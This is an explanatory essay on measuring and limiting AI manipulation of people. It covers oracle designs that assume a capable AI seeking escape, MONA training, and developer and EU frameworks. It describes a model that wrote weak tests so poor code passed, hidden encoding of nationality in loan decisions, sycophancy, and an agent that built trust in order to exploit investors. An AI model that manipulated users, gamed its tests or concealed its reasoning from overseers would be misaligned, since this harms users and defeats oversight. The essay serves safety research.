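People can give fully informed consent only if they know what the chatbot is trying to do, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that this knowledge roughly halved the chatbot's influence. Researchers therefore often describe a study in general terms and explain the rest afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues required participants to pass a quiz on the explanation, so that nobody left believing that an invented fund or sleeping tablet was real. The University of Zurich researchers did much less for the people on Reddit, who didn't know they were in an experiment.

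Some effects are too harmful to produce deliberately in a study. For example, no ethics committee should let researchers test whether a chatbot can persuade people to gamble away their savings. Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes for this reason, and suggest that slight harm to individuals may indicate a risk of large harm across society. But people may be more careful with their savings than with a small bonus.

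Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by testing a safer version of a product, but only if people already use the product. Suppose a company suspects that its AI companion makes users neglect their friends. It could randomly give some existing users a version that encourages them to see other people. The trial would still measure the difference between the two versions, and nobody would be worse off than before unless the change had an unexpected effect.

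### Limiting what an AI system can answer

Some researchers propose designing AI systems that have less opportunity or reason to influence people, so that safety depends less on measuring that influence afterwards. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an *oracle*, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it.

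A *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of some companies. With 32 possible answers, each answer can convey 5 bits, which is too little for a long argument or a moving story. People can consider every answer the oracle might give, which they can't do in an open conversation.

The designers must reward each answer separately, because an oracle that optimized for later rewards might give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous together. Two oracles could cause the same problem. If each can give 32 answers, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and people may not have checked that all of them are safe.

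The restriction makes an AI system much less useful. A doctor who asked which of 32 treatments to use would get only a name, with no reasoning to check. The answer can also come true because people act on it. If the oracle names a share that will rise, investors may buy it and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it.

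For questions that are hard to score, one proposal is to compare the oracle's answer with a random choice. If the oracle recommends a research project, a funder could support that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Because the control group is a single project, luck would strongly affect any single reward.

A *counterfactual oracle* can give longer answers because its reward never depends on people reading them. Occasionally, and at random, the system hides an answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. Its reward is

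*R* = *I* × *S*

where *S* is the score for accuracy, and *I* is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 if people read it. An answer that manipulates readers earns nothing, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of fictional companies. In their simulation, publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. Take a company that would make 6 if nobody saw the forecast. The counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, but when people read this, the profit becomes

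0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

The published forecast is therefore wrong. An oracle rewarded for being right after people had read its forecast would predict 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would be accurate only because it had raised the profit by 75%, and anyone who checked the oracle's record would see no errors.

People want a warning to predict what would happen if they never received it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes the answer will help prevent them. If an oracle is rewarded when its prediction matches what happens after people read it, it would lose reward for a warning that worked, because the predicted harm would not occur.

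The counterfactual design works only for questions that an automated system can score. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people would have to be willing to test the treatment even when the system hid the oracle's answer. They also couldn't put the same question to a second oracle in those cases, because the first might predict the results of people reading the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version that hides answers only in the imaginary world the system uses for planning, so users would still see every real answer. Neither version suits tutoring or everyday conversation, where the purpose is to affect the person.

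An AI with no incentive to manipulate people can still affect what they do. For example, its honest forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank.

### Removing the reward for influencing people later

Farquhar and colleagues propose a less restrictive method for systems that act over many steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to choose each action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards it can expect later. It can therefore learn to do something now, such as winning a user's trust, because this will make a later action pay better. Their method, MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", changes what each action is trained to maximise:

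ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer judges whether an action is likely to be useful later, without seeing how it turns out. The model can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

In the trust game, Dezfouli and colleagues' greedy trustee repaid investors in early rounds so it could take more from them later. Under MONA, later profits would give it no reason to make those repayments. If the trustee were rewarded only for its earnings in each round, it would keep everything from the start, and investors would notice at once. If the overseer also approved of fair repayments, the trustee could learn to make them.

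In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model wrote ten tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code would pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set the researchers had held back. In the loan experiment, MONA stopped the model from encoding nationality, and the model's decisions were about as good as they could be without that information.

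MONA doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy, since one flattering reply can earn a high rating immediately. They also prove that the model still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. This is a serious limitation for persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a single message can produce much of the persuasive effect.

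The method can also keep a program from learning good strategies that people don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so a program trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Writing in early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of that time because the risks were still limited. They advised developers to monitor those systems more closely instead.

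In the loan application experiment, the hidden use of nationality returned when approval for a rewritten application depended on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made. Approval that depends on results rewards a model for influencing whoever produces them. If a developer used people's changed opinions as a training reward, the model could similarly learn new ways to change those opinions. It is safer to use such measurements to decide whether to release a model. But a developer who tests hundreds of versions and keeps the one with the best result is still selecting for whatever produces that result, including any flaw in the measurement.

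### What developers and the EU require

The EU's ban on manipulative AI lets authorities act on likely harm, but neither the ban nor the frameworks that developers follow before releasing a model specify what counts as evidence.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, so the threshold concerns a causal effect.

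Google's framework doesn't require the evidence to come from people. Google may draw on evaluation results, expert judgement and other information, and may use automated tests to check that an updated model remains below a threshold. In practice, it has used human participants. A company representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) said its new manipulation tests included them, and experiments by Akbulut and colleagues supplied results for Gemini 3 Pro's safety documents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, with a section on independent external testing.

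The threshold covers only misuse, where someone deliberately uses the model to manipulate people. A model that learned from users' thumbs-up clicks to flatter them could change many beliefs without anyone misusing it.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, treated persuasion as one of four risks to track before releasing a model, and OpenAI tested GPT-4o's persuasiveness on survey participants. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked risks and said it would address it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI can enforce these rules by examining outputs and accounts, and doesn't have to measure before releasing a model whether it changes people's minds.

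The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. Akbulut and colleagues observe that the code defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. But the code allows several kinds of evaluation, including studies with people, simulations and standard sets of test questions, and doesn't specifically require a trial on people to assess manipulation.

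Google recommends only moderate security against theft for a model that reaches its manipulation threshold. It reasons that the harm would develop fairly slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. Slow harm gives people time to respond, but they can't respond until they discover it.
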